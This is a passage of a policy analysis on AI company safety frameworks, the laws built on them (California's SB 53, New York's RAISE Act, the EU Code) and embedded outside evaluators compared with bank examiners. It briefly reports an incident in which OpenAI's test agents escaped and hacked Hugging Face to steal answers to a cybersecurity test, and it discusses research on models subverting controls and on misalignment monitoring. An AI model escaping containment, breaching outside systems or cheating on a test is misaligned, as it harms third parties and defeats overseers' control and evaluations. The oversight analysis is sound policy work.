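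The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that mature industries might meet, and acknowledge that AI companies have had much less time to develop their practices. They also marked down phrases such as "may consider", because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

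A company with a good framework does not necessarily behave well. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company may also take precautions that its framework leaves out. Rankings therefore depend on which evidence the scorers consider. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

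Other ratings that look beyond the frameworks are also poor. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index. The index found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse in its tracker of the Seoul commitments.

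Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and whether it later removed the promise, but not of whether its filters work or its staff follow the rules. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so their figures don't show how its 2026 rewrite would compare.

### The frameworks become law

Several sets of rules now rely on safety frameworks, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which is similar to the California and New York laws.

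| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Essentially the same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Assess and reduce serious risks; signatories give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria |
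| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

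For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations to impose the same penalty.

SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must not lie about these risks or about whether they follow their frameworks. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows the state attorney general to sue over violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

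The EU's Code gives companies less freedom than SB 53 does in defining their risk thresholds. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the levels.

### How lawmakers borrowed from companies and one another

California's legislators came closer to learning than most of the companies had. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 in 2024, he commissioned a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, and recommended "trust but verify". The following month, Wiener expanded his later, less strict bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, according to his announcement,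 *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The experts could not point to evidence that safety frameworks prevent disasters because none was available. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to produce such evidence. Companies disclose what they do, officials check it, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules. On this view, California adopted the policy partly to learn from it.

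Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's bill originally had different criteria for which models it covered, but the final version uses California's. Both states' laws also use a computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and concluded that they had developed together, through many of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped to write the California report and the Code, and helped to score the White House commitments. The leading AI companies commented on nearly all the proposals. Because legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels were often hearing the same advice, it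 is difficult to distinguish learning from emulation.

### What the laws lost on the way

CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement.

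Requirements for outside checks also proved hard to keep. Wiener added a requirement for independent audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluation, but it makes exceptions for models similar to ones already considered safe and for companies that cannot find suitable experts. Illinois kept a firm requirement for outside checks in SB 315.

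Late changes weakened SB 53 in other ways. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made some safety incidents count only if they cause harm. Companies may now send their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

These changes removed or reduced three of the things that made older safety rules effective: an inspector, a penalty and a trigger. They may also have made the law possible, since Newsom had vetoed its predecessor.

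### The first test in California

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

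SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, though OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A hack that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both categories.

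The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm, and its Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but similar future incidents may not be.

Wiener now says the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request may be sincere, but stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

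In a second dispute, the Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible breach of SB 53. Breaking such a promise could now lead to a fine, whereas in 2024 it would have caused a company only some embarrassment.

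California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The suit shows that the state is willing to take a leading developer to court, but it is much weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because the state had already found that the attack fell outside the law's reporting rule.

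### Is a duty to publish enough?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can argue that the frameworks succeeded by becoming law. Once companies had written and published such policies, it was harder for them to call a legal requirement impractical. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Eight Seoul signatories had still not published a full framework by late 2025, but developers covered by SB 53 must now publish one.

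Critics reply that a company still chooses what to promise. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

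The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model before release, and another writes that it may consult experts where appropriate. If neither consults anyone, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Many frameworks already contained hedged phrases like "where appropriate" before SB 53 passed. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main policy. A company with two documents can put its firmest promises in the one that regulators are less likely to enforce.

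The critics have the stronger argument about the content of the laws, but the supporters are right that legal force matters. France collected far more information about nanomaterials once reporting was compulsory. But French officials specified what companies had to declare, whereas California mostly lets AI developers decide how much to commit to. SB 53 therefore does more to enforce companies' commitments than to strengthen them. The EU's approach is more demanding in both respects, provided the Commission uses its powers.

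California may soon go further, as Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development and set "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the safety incidents it receives, the law firm ZwillGen notes. Unless legislators change the definition, companies will have no duty to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the summary could leave it out.

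## Bank examiners and the evaluators placed inside AI companies

SB 53 lets AI developers decide whether outsiders check their models and how much those outsiders see. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his argument that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic let in its first such team in October, and OpenAI announced a similar programme in November. Both programmes place outsiders inside the company, as bank examination does, but the evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners.

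### How examiners work inside a bank

Several agencies supervise American banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Federal law lets their examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and records, and question its staff under oath. Most banks have a full examination every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, examiners work all year, and many have had desks in the banks' offices.

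Examiners grade a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure) on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market movements. A poor grade makes deposit insurance more expensive and can block a merger. The bank is not allowed to disclose its grades, partly because news of a bad one could lead depositors to rush to withdraw their money.

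When examiners find a problem, they tell the bank to correct it. If the bank does not, their agency can issue a formal order, fine the bank or its managers, and ban people from the industry. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap lasted until 2025.

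Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose the examiners or send them away. A bank can change its main regulator by switching between a national and a state charter, but the new regulator will also have the right to inspect it.

### How bank examination has failed

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised and depended on them for information. One person told Beim this had set in within three weeks. Economists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates or to see things as they do. An examiner who sits among a bank's staff every day learns more about the bank but may also find it harder to criticise them. Senior examiners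 must now wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined.

Examiners can also see a problem and act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's review, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's grade, but the bank failed before they did. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

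The review partly blamed a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive and led them to gather more evidence before acting. The agencies have since moved further in that direction. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged them to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. AI companies are therefore borrowing from a system of supervision that may be getting weaker.

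### Access on the companies' terms

The six METR staff at Anthropic have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

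OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to study different subjects (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic and with bank examination.

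| | Large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The government agency | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Who can end the access | The agency | Anthropic, since no law requires it | OpenAI, which also decides on requests for more |
| Who may publish | The agency publishes formal orders; grades and reports stay secret | METR | Transluce, but only about released models |
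| What the company may remove | Nothing from the examiner's findings | Certain sensitive information | It may request cuts of any non-public information |
| What follows a bad finding | Orders, fines, limits on growth | Publicity; Anthropic decides what to do | A full report to a board committee, and publicity; OpenAI decides what to do |

The restriction to released models could hide a lot. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not see those results. They will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, along with everything else OpenAI removes from the public report. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay releases, so a bad finding will at least reach people who could act on it. Transluce can also complain to the committee if OpenAI restricts its access, and it has promised to publish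 which requests OpenAI declined.

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

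Bank examiners and AI evaluators both need to talk to staff, because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. A rule that the company must be told before a conversation takes place will discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless welcomes OpenAI's programme because the evaluators are credible and the company admitted them voluntarily, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

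### Money and friendship

AI evaluators could be captured much as bank examiners have been. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although it has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but a bank that dislikes its examiners' findings still owes the fee, whereas Anthropic could hire another evaluator. Transluce is taking only computing power, equipment and workspace as payment from OpenAI.

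Gyges objects to METR mainly because of its social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's July 2026 policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. These rules are sensible, but they allow ordinary friendships with employees, and it would be hard to find experts without any in such a small field.

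### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, reassured METR, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

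*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, examines the company's August assessment of misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The three METR researchers started before the new arrangement, did not have employee-like access, and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. The review is therefore an early result of letting outsiders read private documents, and we can learn little from it about placing them inside the company.

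The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the company's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

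METR had much deeper access for two reports it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told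 readers more.

A small difference in the speedup of progress matters when the speedup is close to twofold, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled. If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed that threshold and heavily redacts the public report, its policy requires a full outside review. Below the threshold, such a review is mostly optional. A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold can therefore also decide how much scrutiny it must accept.

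*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. The terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

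### Publicity instead of orders

Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, doubts that evaluators can achieve much without an examiner's powers. She says they would resemble an internal compliance department if a company chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto. He thinks they can still record risks that developers missed and force a company to make an informed decision before a release.

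Ziegler's argument works only if the evaluators report in time. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and decide what to do about the models. When outside review is compulsory, Anthropic may send the report to reviewers after that approval, and it asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the review earlier. METR's November verdict on the July models came 16 weeks after the date it covered. Evaluators who work inside the company could raise a concern sooner, but they cannot make anyone hold off on a decision until the concern is resolved.

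The right to publish gives AI evaluators one advantage over bank examiners. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and shareholders could not see its supervisors' warnings, so they could not press the bank to act on them. An AI company has no depositors who might panic, which removes one of the main reasons for secrecy. METR's November findings also reached people who can change the rules, and NPR reports that they led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Heavy redaction weakens this advantage because legislators and rival experts cannot test the conclusion.

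Giving evaluators stronger powers would leave open what they should measure. A bank with $4 billion of core capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 4 per cent, below the American minimum of 4.5 per cent, so its examiner does not have to win an argument about whether the bank is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" companies is premature. Until researchers develop such methods, even an evaluator with the power to stop a release would often have to rely on judgement, which the company could easily dispute.
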